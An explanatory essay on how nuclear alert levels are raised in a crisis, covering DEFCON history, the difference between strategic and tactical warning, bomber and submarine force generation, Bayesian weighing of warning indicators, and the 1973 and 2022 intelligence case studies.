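# Raising nuclear alert levels in a crisis: who decides, on what warning, and what automated analysis could change

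## What is a nuclear alert, and how does it differ from a launch decision?

Late on October 24, 1973, a group of American officials led by Secretary of State Henry Kissinger ordered US forces worldwide to a higher state of readiness, although no missile was in the air. American intelligence had reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and Kissinger feared that Moscow was about to land troops in the middle of the Arab-Israeli war, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*.

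A nuclear alert is an order that makes nuclear forces readier for war, for example by recalling crews to base and loading weapons onto more bombers, without giving anyone permission to use them. The United States and Russia keep part of their arsenals ready to launch even when there is no crisis, which planners call day-to-day alert, and an alert decision raises forces above that baseline. Officials usually base that decision on intelligence about what an adversary seems to be preparing. A launch decision comes later, if at all, and a leader may have to make it based on satellite and radar data, with missiles already on the way.

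### From intelligence to execution

A crisis that ran through every stage on the way to nuclear use would go roughly like this:

1. Intelligence agencies collect signs of what an adversary intends and is preparing.
2. Officials decide whether to raise the alert level, which is an ordered state of readiness that tells forces which preparations to make.
3. The forces make those preparations. Planners call this force generation: bringing more weapons, vehicles and crews from peacetime status to readiness for launch.
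4. Satellites and radars detect an attack.
5. A leader decides whether to launch.
6. Crews receive the order, check that it is authentic and carry it out.

The steps before detection can take days. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a fight over trimming a tree, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces in South Korea. Smithsonian magazine ranks that alert among the fastest-developing on record, yet it still lasted nearly three days. Generation alone can take most of a day. In 1973 the pilot of an FB-111A bomber in New Hampshire got the call at 1:30 a.m., and the aircraft was ready at 6:30 p.m.

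*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach the United States in under half an hour, and that satellites take the first few minutes to detect the launch. In the remaining time, officers have to assess the warning and reach the president, and the order has to reach the crews in time for them to carry it out. This may leave the president only a few minutes to decide.

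Real crises need not follow the list. According to a 2014 post on the blog Disaster-Wise, several of the incidents closest to nuclear war lasted less than ten minutes, too short for anyone to order a change of alert level. A leader could also decide to strike first, with no attack showing on radar. And a leader can raise the alert level without any warning of an attack. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) describes how Richard Nixon secretly raised readiness in October 1969 to make Moscow put pressure on North Vietnam.

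On paper, American procedure separates alerting from launching. The *Emergency Action Procedures* of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979, revised 1984), the heads of the armed services, has separate chapters for alert messages and nuclear execution messages. It defines the "release" of nuclear weapons as an authorization that the president grants to a commander through the Joint Chiefs. Raising the alert level does not grant that authorization. During the alert of October 1973, the officers in a missile launch center in Montana took their launch keys out of the safe and laid them on the console, where they stayed until the alert ended two days later.

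### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice, mostly from intelligence, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Tactical warning is notice from sensors, such as satellites and radars, that an adversary has launched an attack. Alert decisions rest mostly on strategic warning.

Official usage is messier than this. In Instruction 534-16, a 2011 document on missile warning that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs American nuclear forces, defines strategic warning as a notification that hostilities "may be imminent". The notification could come minutes, hours, days or longer ahead, probably from intelligence. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, points out that nuclear strategists usually have a longer period in mind. Herb Lin, who reviewed the analysis,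 objected that "imminent" could refer either to sensors detecting a missile attack that is minutes away or to a judgment, based mostly on non-technical signs, that an attack will come within hours or days.

The terms become more confusing because, under the same instruction, a system called Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment supplies "strategic" missile warning. In that phrase, "strategic" refers to the long-range missiles that threaten North America, as opposed to the shorter-range ones that threaten troops in a theater of war. It does not refer to how early the warning arrives.

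Introductions to the subject have adopted the sensor-based usage. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, classify ground radars, satellites and airborne detectors as strategic warning, and their example of a potential threat is a missile launch "or unusual activity in an adversary's military posture". Detecting a launch and interpreting unusual activity are different problems. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to improve strategic warning, partly by combining sensor data to tell real warheads from decoys. A machine could become excellent at that without helping to judge whether an adversary means to attack next week. Below, strategic warning means notice before an attack begins, and tactical warning means detection of an attack in progress, whatever label a government or an author uses.

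Tactical warning at least concerns a physical event, so officers can check it. The United States looks for launches with both infrared satellites and radar, which work on different principles and are unlikely to make the same mistake together. False warnings still occur. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* covers several from 1979 and 1980, including reports that more than a thousand missiles were heading for the United States. STRATCOM concedes in its instruction, as quoted by Hayes, that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

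Strategic warning comes before any launch, so analysts have to judge preparations that may have an innocent explanation and intentions that the other side's leaders may not have settled yet.

### The DEFCON scale

The best-known alert levels are the American DEFCON (defense readiness condition) levels, which the Joint Chiefs introduced in 1959. A lower number means higher readiness. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) reproduces the original descriptions and the code names that commanders use in exercises so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real alert.

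| Level | Exercise term | What the Joint Chiefs meant by it in 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness, which forces can sustain indefinitely alongside routine training |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | More intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | "Certain portions" of the forces go above normal readiness |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum; some deployments and civil measures may be necessary |
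| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness to execute war plans |

The wording of the DEFCON levels is deliberately general. Each command keeps its own plans for each level, and a DEFCON order directs commanders to carry them out. Older, finer scales survived within the new system. When NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, matched its own readiness conditions to the DEFCON levels, two fell within DEFCON 3 and two more within DEFCON 2. Planners labeled being under attack separately from getting ready, using two "emergency conditions" beyond the five levels, which the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes as national reactions to an ICBM attack, with missiles in the air.

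Military commands can be at different alert levels at the same time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most of the American military was at DEFCON 3, while Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, was at DEFCON 2. As the crisis wound down, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) told the secretary of defense that commands could return to DEFCON 5 except where particular situations required a higher level. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen alerts limited to certain areas since 1959, some of which commanders imposed on single units, but only four worldwide alerts.

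The DEFCON scale is also used in non-nuclear crises. In January 1991, at the start of the war with Iraq, the captain of the battleship *Wisconsin* announced that the ship was at DEFCON 2. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials went to DEFCON 3 worldwide because it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said they knew it was poorly suited to an attack by terrorists with hijacked airliners. The order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert.

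A DEFCON number is an unreliable guide to what nuclear forces are doing. The 1973 DEFCON order made little immediate difference to the American fleet in the Mediterranean, which was already confronting Soviet warships at close range. In 1969, Strategic Air Command put its bombers on higher alert and the navy raised its readiness, but the Joint Chiefs instructed commanders not to change the DEFCON. The government does not publish the current level, and the figures on private websites are estimates.

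### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching after sensors detect an attack and before its weapons arrive. Countries may want this option because missiles in silos are fixed targets at known locations, and a president who waits to see whether the warning is real may lose them. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) objects to the pressure this creates to fire on a warning that could be false. Missiles on submarines at sea don't create this pressure because they are not vulnerable in the same way. The organization wanted the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert and also to remove rapid-launch options from its war plans. The second step matters because a country that took only the first could put its missiles back on high alert in a crisis. It would then face the same launch decision as before, after first deciding whether to raise the alert.

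### Nuclear command, control and communications

Warnings and orders travel through nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, which consists of the people, procedures and systems that inform leaders and carry their orders. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components in the American system, including warning satellites, radars, underground and airborne command posts, and the radio links to submarines and bombers. The Pentagon assigns NC3 five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. Its definition of decision-making covers moving nuclear weapons as well as using them, so it includes alert decisions. But NC3's famous design standard, the "always/never" requirement, is about launch. Crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential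 authority. A system could meet that requirement even if officials raised the alert level for bad reasons or failed to raise it when they should have.

### Two ways to get an alert wrong

Officials can raise readiness against an adversary who was not going to attack (a false positive) or fail to raise it against one who was (a false negative). Because they can call off an alert but cannot call back a missile, alerting can seem like the cautious choice whenever the intelligence is unclear.

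The other side can see an alert and may mistake precautions for preparations to strike. In November 1983 Soviet air forces went on alert in response to a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer 83. Although no attack was coming, the Soviet alert came close to setting off an American alert, but Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who oversaw the exercise, decided not to escalate. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) quotes Perroots asking afterwards what might have happened "if we had begun a precautionary generation of forces". The CIA acknowledged in its response that the consequences could have been serious.

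Frequent alerts also wear people out and can provoke a political backlash. The FB-111A pilot in New Hampshire had slept less than two hours in the previous 36 and might have to fly to another base in bad weather, with the bomber heavier than the pilot had ever flown it.

Failing to alert leaves bombers unarmed and crews at home when an attack comes. It also gives up the chance to make an adversary reconsider, which was Kissinger's aim. Israel had made a similar mistake with its conventional forces a little over two weeks before the American alert. Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise on October 6 and inflicted heavy losses in the first days.

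Even with hindsight, it can be hard to tell which mistake officials made, or whether they made one. The Soviet Union sent no troops to Egypt after October 24, 1973. Burr and Kimball conclude that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was bluffing about intervention and that Kissinger and the National Security Council overreacted. They may well be right, but the Soviet Union would also have sent no troops if the alert had deterred it.

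## What changes when nuclear forces are made ready for war?

An order to raise readiness affects bombers much more than missiles in silos. In peacetime, American bombers carry no nuclear weapons, while American silo missiles are already armed and ready to fire, so the order changes almost nothing for them. If officials don't order an alert in time, the main risk is to bombers and to submarines in port.

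### What each kind of force has to do

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 400 Minuteman III missiles in American silos, each with one warhead. The launch procedure takes about two minutes, according to *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* (Brown and Lewis). An alert may bring in more guards and make crews more tense, but the missile fields would look much the same in foreign satellite images as they did the day before.

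Taking silo missiles off alert is laborious. When the United States took 450 older Minuteman IIs off alert in 1991, launch crews first removed the control panels and codes they would have needed to pass on a launch order. Maintenance teams then visited every silo to install a switch that blocked launch, according to Strategic Air Command's *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991). Putting the missiles back on alert would have required sending the teams back to the silos.

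The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, and eight to ten of them are usually at sea. Kristensen and colleagues think that four or five of these are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas and that the others at sea could get there in hours or days. To raise readiness, the navy would move those other boats into position and send out whatever it could from port, though boats under repair might not be able to leave. Satellites can be used to count empty berths, but not to track a submarine once it dives. The navy can reverse the move by calling the boats home, but if it has sent them all out at once, it will probably face a backlog of overdue maintenance.

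Bombers need the most preparation. Ground crews bring weapons out of storage and load them, aircrews move to quarters near the runway, and the aircraft may then scatter to other airfields or take off and wait in the air. In 1991 Strategic Air Command (SAC) expected to do this for its whole bomber force within 24 hours. The FB-111A bombers in New Hampshire took 17 hours in 1973. Barksdale in Louisiana, one of today's three nuclear bomber bases, has no working nuclear weapons storage until a new facility opens, so its B-52s would presumably have to fly elsewhere to be loaded or wait for weapons to be delivered.

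The Air Force rehearses readying bombers for war every April at Minot, North Dakota. Since 2019 its bombers have also practiced moving between small airfields, some in Canada, so that an attacker would have to hit more places.

An adversary can see much of this and can easily misread some of it. Small fins on the sides of the fuselage distinguish a nuclear-capable B-52 from a conventional one. But the Air Force often sends the two kinds abroad together, so Kristensen and colleagues worry that another country could mistake a conventional deployment for a nuclear signal. To reverse the alert, crews unload the weapons and tow them back to storage.

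Unlike the United States, Russia also has long-range missiles on trucks. Crews raise their readiness by driving the launchers out of garrison and hiding them in the countryside, probably within hours. To stand down, they drive the launchers back. Satellites may detect the launchers leaving but then lose track of them. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), Russia has given at least five mobile missile divisions a laser system called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites.

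Warheads in storage need the most handling. Soldiers have to move them by road or rail and then attach them to missiles or load them onto aircraft, a step called mating. Most Russian short-range weapons would need this, and analysts believe many Indian and Pakistani ones would too. How long it takes depends on the distance and the number of specialist crews available. The process also leaves visible signs. At Asipovichy in Belarus, where Russia appears to be preparing a depot, satellite images show a four-layered security perimeter and a new rail line with a loading platform. To stand down, soldiers have to move the live warheads again, back to storage.

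### How Strategic Air Command kept bombers ready

During the Cold War, SAC kept part of its force in fighting position at all times so that its bombers would not depend on someone ordering an alert in time. General Thomas Power, who took over the command in 1957, explained why in a memorandum to the crews that November. Only strategic warning would give a commander time to move into fighting position, and Power did not expect to get it. He thought the Soviet Union would attack by surprise and that ballistic missiles would soon cut tactical warning to a fraction of an hour.

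SAC started ground alert on October 1, 1957. Loaded bombers stood near the runway with crews close by, ready to take off within 15 minutes. SAC aimed to keep a third of its aircraft on alert, a figure planners based on what training, manpower and supplies would allow. It had 11 percent on alert in 1957 and reached a third in 1960. President Kennedy then raised the target to half, which SAC met in July 1961 with 1.8 crews for every aircraft. SAC also split wings of 45 B-52s into groups of 15 and spread them over more bases, which gave Soviet planners more targets and let the bombers get off the ground faster.

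SAC kept some bombers in the air. In a 1959 test called Head Start II, one wing kept five B-52s airborne around the clock for four months, on 24-hour flights. In 1961, Washington let SAC announce the flights, but only as "airborne indoctrination training". The flights stopped in 1968, shortly after a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland. SAC's historians say the accidents alone would not have ended the program. Airborne alert had also become too expensive, and by then the country had missiles in hardened silos that could survive an attack and respond quickly.

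The rest of the bombers were a reserve that SAC could add to the alert force, and the more warning it had, the more bombers it could add. In its history of fiscal year 1974, Strategic Air Command (1974) described this expansion in terms of Force Generation Levels. An aircraft was "generated" once crews had fully prepared it for its wartime mission. Planners sorted the aircraft into lettered groups. A unit with 15 B-52Gs or B-52Hs, for example, supplied five sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) to the "Charlie" group, and the "Foxtrot" group included the remaining aircraft with effective missions in the war plan. SAC had worked out the timing in advance, but any bomber that was ready early went on alert early.

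The plan assumed there would be enough trained people, but sometimes there were not. On one day in November 1969, with much of the command fighting in Southeast Asia, SAC could not have put 66 of its generated bombers on alert because it lacked the crews. Its plan for units returning from that war allowed 12 days before they resumed any alert duty and another 33 to reach the required number. Part of that time was for flight training and relearning the nuclear mission.

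Commanders could also run short. When SAC went to DEFCON 3 in October 1973, it did not have enough generals for its airborne command posts and the other duties the alert required. SAC let some generals stay at their normal posts, on call by telephone, which left none at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, where a backup command aircraft waited. Major General Ray Sitton, the head of operations, concluded that this would have hindered a "positive control launch", in which bombers take off but need a further order before they attack.

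### Why the bombers left alert in 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered all American strategic bombers off alert. A coup by Communist hardliners in Moscow had collapsed the month before, Soviet troops had largely left Eastern Europe, and Bush said that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe "with little or no warning" was no longer a realistic threat. He also hoped to give the Soviet government a reason to spend less on arms. Cost was a concern for the United States too, and Strategic Air Command had already ended its round-the-clock airborne command post flights in 1990.

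Only about 40 bombers were still on day-to-day alert by then. Crews at 12 bases unloaded them the next day, and the last was off alert by 3 p.m.

In Power's terms, the United States decided that it could count on strategic warning after all. Its bombers have depended on it ever since.

### Who is ready in 2026

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 1,770 warheads deployed: 400 on silo missiles, 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases and 100 at air bases in Europe. About 60 bombers have nuclear missions, but fewer are in working order at any one time; the last detailed treaty data, from September 2022, listed 43. In September 2026 the Air Force began a campaign to get more B-52s and non-nuclear B-1s fit to fly by speeding up spare parts and depot maintenance (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*). The campaign could affect how many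 bombers the country can make ready for war as much as any change in alert procedure.

Russia's peacetime posture looks similar. Of its roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, about 890 are on land-based missiles and 700 on submarines. The missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes. Russia's roughly 60 bombers normally fly without nuclear weapons. About 200 bomber weapons may be in storage at two air bases, Engels and Ukrainka, but Ukrainian drones have driven most of the bombers away from Engels, so Russia might have to reunite some aircraft with their weapons before arming them. President Putin said in December 2024 that Russia's shorter-range nuclear forces should also stay on "constant alert". Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that the warheads for these shorter-range forces have left storage in normal times.

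The other three long-established nuclear powers have smaller forces. Britain relies on submarines alone and keeps one on patrol. Its missiles are at several days' notice to fire, so it could raise readiness considerably without any change showing on satellite images. France also keeps at least one submarine at sea and has nuclear missiles for its fighter aircraft. China long stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles, but it has built three large silo fields, which would let it keep many more missiles loaded in peacetime.

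### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year. The United States rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal", but Russia says it still intends to stay within the limits.

Uploading, or putting more warheads on missiles, gives a force more weapons to generate but usually takes much longer than generation. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days but would need months to load its submarines fully and several years to change the warheads on all its land-based missiles. Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that each country could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double its deployed forces within a few years. If both estimates are right, bombers would probably account for most of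 the early increase.

In February 2026, the US Air Force's Global Strike Command told reporters that, if the president directed it to, it could put several warheads on each Minuteman III missile and make all 76 B-52s nuclear-capable, up from 46, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Nobody has said publicly how long the missile work would take, and some missiles would need new hardware to carry the extra warheads. The navy could also send submarines out with more missiles, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

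On March 3 the Air Force test-launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile with two re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, according to Air Force Materiel Command. The Air Force runs such tests from time to time and plans them long in advance, so the launch is weak evidence of a decision to add warheads to missiles. As of early 2026 the government had announced no plan to do so or to put bombers back on alert.

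### How many American warheads would survive a surprise attack?

A rough calculation with the 2026 estimates gives an idea of what generation is worth. It rests on these assumptions:

1. The attack destroys every silo, bomber base and submarine port in the United States, with every weapon still there.
2. Sensors detect the attack, but the president launches nothing before it lands.
3. Every submarine at sea survives. In the day-to-day posture that means eight to ten boats with about 90 warheads each.
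4. In the generated posture, the navy has sent out all the submarine warheads now deployed, about 970, which would fill roughly 11 boats.
5. In the generated posture, crews have loaded all 300 weapons kept at bomber bases, and between half and all of them get away in time. (Half is a guess.) Spread over 43 bombers, that is about seven weapons each, well below what a B-2 or B-52 can carry.
6. The bombs in Europe and the warheads in reserve storage do not count, and neither do later losses to malfunctions or air defenses.

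| Force | Warheads in place | Survivors, day-to-day | Survivors, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Submarines | 970 | 720–900 | 970 |
| Bombers | 300 | 0 | 150–300 |
| Total | 1,670 | 720–900 | 1,120–1,270 |

On these numbers, readying the forces for war saves between 220 and 550 warheads. It also makes more of the surviving warheads usable at once. In the day-to-day posture, only the four or five submarines on hard alert, which together carry 360 to 450 warheads, could fire immediately.

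The assumption about silos does not affect the gain from generation. If a tenth of the missiles survived, both totals would rise by 40, and if the president launched all of them on warning, both would rise by 400. The assumption about submarines matters far more, because an adversary who found and sank a single boat would remove about 90 warheads.

Even with no warning of an attack, the United States would probably keep more than 700 warheads it could use, provided that someone with the authority to order a launch survived and could still contact the submarines. Officials who delay an alert because the intelligence is ambiguous risk losing the bombers and a few submarines, but not the country's ability to retaliate. I think this is a fairly strong reason not to rush.

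Loading more warheads onto missiles (uploading) could increase the number of warheads that survive an attack as much as readying more forces (generation). Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has up to 1,920 warheads for its submarines, counting those in storage. If these were spread evenly over 14 boats, each would carry about 137, and the eight to ten boats normally at sea would carry roughly 1,100 to 1,370. The navy would need time to load them, but it could do so outside a crisis. Adding warheads to the silo missiles would not increase the number that survive, since under these assumptions all of those missiles would be destroyed in their silos.

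## What can strategic warning show?

American bombers now depend on intelligence analysts for the hours or days of notice they need. Analysts can often tell that another country's forces are preparing for something, but it is much harder to tell whether its leaders intend to attack.

### The indications-and-warning method

Cynthia Grabo worked on strategic warning for the American government for three decades, mostly with the Watch Committee, an interagency group that met every week to look for signs of attack. Her book *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) explains the method, called indications and warning. Analysts first draw up a list of indicators, the steps a particular country would probably take before going to war, based on military logic, the country's doctrine and its behavior in earlier crises. Evidence that the country is taking one of these steps is an indication.

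Many warning signs are mundane. An army that expects casualties needs blood, drugs and doctors, and one that expects air raids may stack spare rails beside its railways. A burst of realistic exercises may be a rehearsal, but over a period of weeks a sudden halt to routine training is usually more worrying. Commanders who expect to fight call their units back to base, so an army that looks quiet could be on alert.

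Analysts then look for departures from normal and try to fit them together. Grabo recommended a chronology that lists every odd event or rumor under the date it happened, however late the report arrived. The chronology may show that seemingly unrelated steps started at about the same time, which suggests that someone gave an order.

Warning analysts have to infer more than they can prove. Specialists who track foreign military units normally wait until they have identified a unit before they record that it has moved. They took ten months to accept that two North Vietnamese regiments had reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. A warning analyst who sees two units mobilizing assumes that others probably are too. This is faster, but it produces more false alarms.

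Grabo suggested five questions to help infer a country's intentions from its preparations. Are its leaders committed to their goal? Could military force achieve it? Do they have enough strength to succeed, or are they building it? Have they run out of other options? Is the risk tolerable? If every answer is yes, an attack is likely. Grabo admitted that the test fails when leaders miscalculate, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

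### Why mobilization is ambiguous

An exercise, a precaution, a bluff and a real preparation for war can all involve moving troops, calling up reservists and keeping headquarters staff working through the night. Governments use this similarity to disguise their plans. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union announced exercises in and around Czechoslovakia, and gave a detailed scenario for one of them. According to Grabo, its forces held no real exercises there that summer. The announcements were cover for the invasion, but many American intelligence reports repeated them as fact.

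Grabo still thought people exaggerated the ambiguity. Some steps, such as full national mobilization or the release of nuclear weapons to commanders, almost never happen in peacetime. Big mobilizations are also expensive, so governments rarely order them as a bluff. But a government that expects to be attacked may take the same steps as one planning an attack. The Soviet alert during Able Archer 83 was an example of this on a smaller scale.

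For armies, Grabo advised comparing the build-up with what the country would need for defense. If it has massed far more troops than that, it is probably planning an offensive. This method works poorly for nuclear forces because a loaded bomber looks the same whether it is meant to strike first or to survive an attack and retaliate. A country that fears a surprise attack also has good reason to load every bomber it has.

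Silo missiles show even fewer signs of preparation, because they are always ready. Grabo conceded that a country with long-range nuclear missiles could in theory attack with almost no visible preparation. Most analysts did not expect this, because they thought relations would deteriorate first and other military measures would be visible. If they were right, most of the physical evidence would come from bombers, submarines, command posts and civil defense.

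Even analysts who are sure an attack is coming may not know when. *Strategic Warning*, an article on the CIA's website, gives the example of the Normandy landings of 1944, which surprised the Germans even though they fully expected an invasion. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on August 20, 1968, had mobilized and moved to the border in early May. A government that raised its alert level at the first good evidence might have to keep it raised for months.

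### Conventional and nuclear forces together

Some weapons can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. When a Russian Iskander missile launcher leaves its garrison, a satellite photograph may not show which kind of warhead it carries. *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that such weapons have weakened a barrier that used to slow escalation.

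Militaries also increasingly use the same sensor networks to warn of nuclear attack and to support conventional fighting. For much of the nuclear age, governments kept the two kinds of sensors largely separate. An enemy in a conventional war had little to gain by attacking the nuclear warning sensors, so an attack on them would have been a clear sign of something worse. Now an enemy might blind a satellite to protect its tanks, and the satellite's owner might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to begin. For reasons like this, CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* questions the old assumption that better surveillance makes crises easier to manage.

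### How much does one more indicator add?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preparing an attack in any given month. A warning sign, such as the dispersal of its bombers, appears in 90 percent of months with real preparations and 5 percent of months without them. Over 1,000 months, analysts would see the sign about once because of real preparations and about 50 times because of exercises, precautions or bluffs. When they see it, the probability that the country is preparing an attack is therefore only about 1.8 percent.

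Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds. The indicator is 18 times as common in real cases as in false ones (90 divided by 5), so seeing it multiplies the odds by 18, from 1:999 to 18:999. A second indicator with the same rates multiplies them by 18 again, to 324:999, which is a probability of about 24 percent.

The second step is valid only if the two indicators are independent, meaning that, whether or not an attack is coming, seeing one does not make the other more likely. Often they are not independent, since a large exercise might both disperse the bombers and increase military radio traffic. If the radio traffic follows bomber dispersal in 95 percent of real cases and 90 percent of false ones, it multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.06, raising the probability from 1.8 to 1.9 percent. Grabo's *Warning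 Intelligence* (1987) describes a similar problem, in which several apparently separate sources are all repeating one original report.

The starting probability matters as much as the indicators. In a severe crisis, an analyst might reasonably begin at 1 in 20.

| Evidence so far | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator checked yet | 0.1% | 5% |
| One indicator | 1.8% | 49% |
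| A second, independent indicator | 24% | 94% |
| A second indicator that usually accompanies the first | 1.9% | 50% |

Two analysts can therefore agree about what every photograph shows and still disagree about the danger. Bomber dispersal is also weaker evidence during a conventional war. If the country would disperse its bombers in 45 percent of wartime months even without planning a nuclear attack, seeing them disperse would only double the estimated odds of one.

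The absence of an indicator is also evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely analysts were to notice the indicator. Seeing no bombers disperse cuts the odds of an attack by almost nine-tenths if analysts would always detect a dispersal, but by less than a third if they would detect it only a third of the time. Grabo worried that officials would mistake a lack of information for reassurance. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent missiles and thousands of troops to Cuba, and no rumor of the Soviet preparations at home reached the West.

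Researchers have applied Bayes' theorem to past crises. One reconstruction put the odds of missiles in Cuba at more than 3 to 1 against in mid-September 1962 and at even by the end of the first week of October, a week before the United States discovered them. That result is impressive, but people who know how a crisis ended can more easily pick out the reports that mattered. Grabo also expected analysts who disliked a result to adjust their inputs until they got one they preferred. Grabo thought the main benefit of the exercise was that it made people look at each piece of evidence separately.

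Even a low probability of attack can justify action. Grabo thought that an estimated 10 percent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have persuaded commanders to disperse the fleet. If the chance of attack is 1.8 percent, an alert is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than about 56 times as much harm in a real attack as the alert itself causes. That ratio falls to about four if the chance is 24 percent. For nuclear forces, the harm from an alert includes the risk that it provokes an attack, and nobody has a reliable figure for that risk.

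### Israel in 1973

In the first days of October 1973, Egypt massed troops and bridging equipment along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, while Syrian forces gathered opposite the Golan Heights. Soviet advisers' families hurriedly left both countries. But Israeli military intelligence rated war unlikely until the final hours before it began.

Its analysts had assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The answer to Grabo's question about military strength seemed to be a clear no. The Israelis were largely right that Egypt could not defeat them. But President Anwar Sadat expected political gains even from an unsuccessful attack, and the Israelis were wrong to think that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal.

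When Egypt mobilized in the spring of 1973, Israeli commanders called up some reserves even though their intelligence chief thought war unlikely. No attack came, so by October he had a good record, and another Egyptian exercise looked familiar.

Before the 1973 war, Israel's defense plans depended on having time to call up reserves, and its leaders expected a clear warning. They received one only on the morning of the attack. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses the war as a case study of the danger of making plans that depend on a clear warning. Copple argues that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security.

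The political scientist Richard Betts regards this kind of failure as common. *Surprise Attack* (Betts 1982) finds missed chances to respond to warnings in three Arab-Israeli conflicts, at Pearl Harbor and in Korea. Betts had argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that such failures are inevitable, and that the psychology of leaders causes more of them than analysts' failure to spot the evidence. The Israeli case fits only partly, because analysts had the evidence and they, rather than leaders, explained it away. Grabo thought Betts's kind of pessimism went too far, since there were nearly always significant indications that someone could have read correctly. That is true, but the people who misread them in October 1973 had good reasons for doing so.

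### Ukraine in 2021–22

Russia's build-up before it invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, was publicly known. Commercial satellites photographed the camps, and in the week before the invasion American officials estimated that Russia had as many as 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine. Moscow said its troops were exercising and announced on February 15 that some were going home. It had massed forces near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then pulled some back without invading.

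The American and British governments forecast an invasion. French and German officials knew about the same troops but doubted that Russia would attempt a full-scale invasion. In late January, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Western leaders not to spread panic. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to bring Russia enormous losses and thought Moscow had other options. In effect, the French had answered no to the last two of Grabo's questions. They were right about the losses, but Putin either did not foresee them or accepted them.

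By the fall of 2021, the Americans had intelligence about Russian war plans as well as troop counts. In November the CIA's director, William Burns, flew to Moscow to warn the Russian government against invading Ukraine. Allies who could not examine the sources themselves had to decide how far to trust the Americans, whose claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had been wrong.

American analysts correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine but overrated the Russian army, which many of them expected to take Kyiv within days. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and this one belongs near the successful end. The case is only modest evidence about nuclear warning. Russia needed months to assemble an invasion force, whereas a country could load its bombers in a day, leaving allies little time to compare assessments.

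### The warning paradox

If a government acts on a warning and the adversary backs down, no attack follows and the warning looks like a false positive. Grabo noted that warning successes often go unnoticed because people can rarely prove that a forecast prevented a disaster. In Grabo's view, the United States did not attack the missile sites in Cuba in October 1962 because the Soviet Union, which thought an attack was likely, agreed to remove the missiles. Anyone in Moscow who had predicted an American attack would therefore have turned out to be wrong.

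Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 is hard to classify for the same reason. Sadat later wrote that Egypt had not intended to fight that May, but some historians think it planned an attack and then postponed it. If Sadat was telling the truth, the alert was unnecessary. If not, the alert may have helped delay a war, and Israeli commanders learned the wrong lesson from it.

The paradox also lets bad forecasters claim after any quiet month that their warning worked. The best check is evidence from the other side, such as a canceled attack order, but this may take decades to emerge. If Putin had called off the invasion in February 2022, the Americans would have had trouble convincing their allies that the danger had been real.

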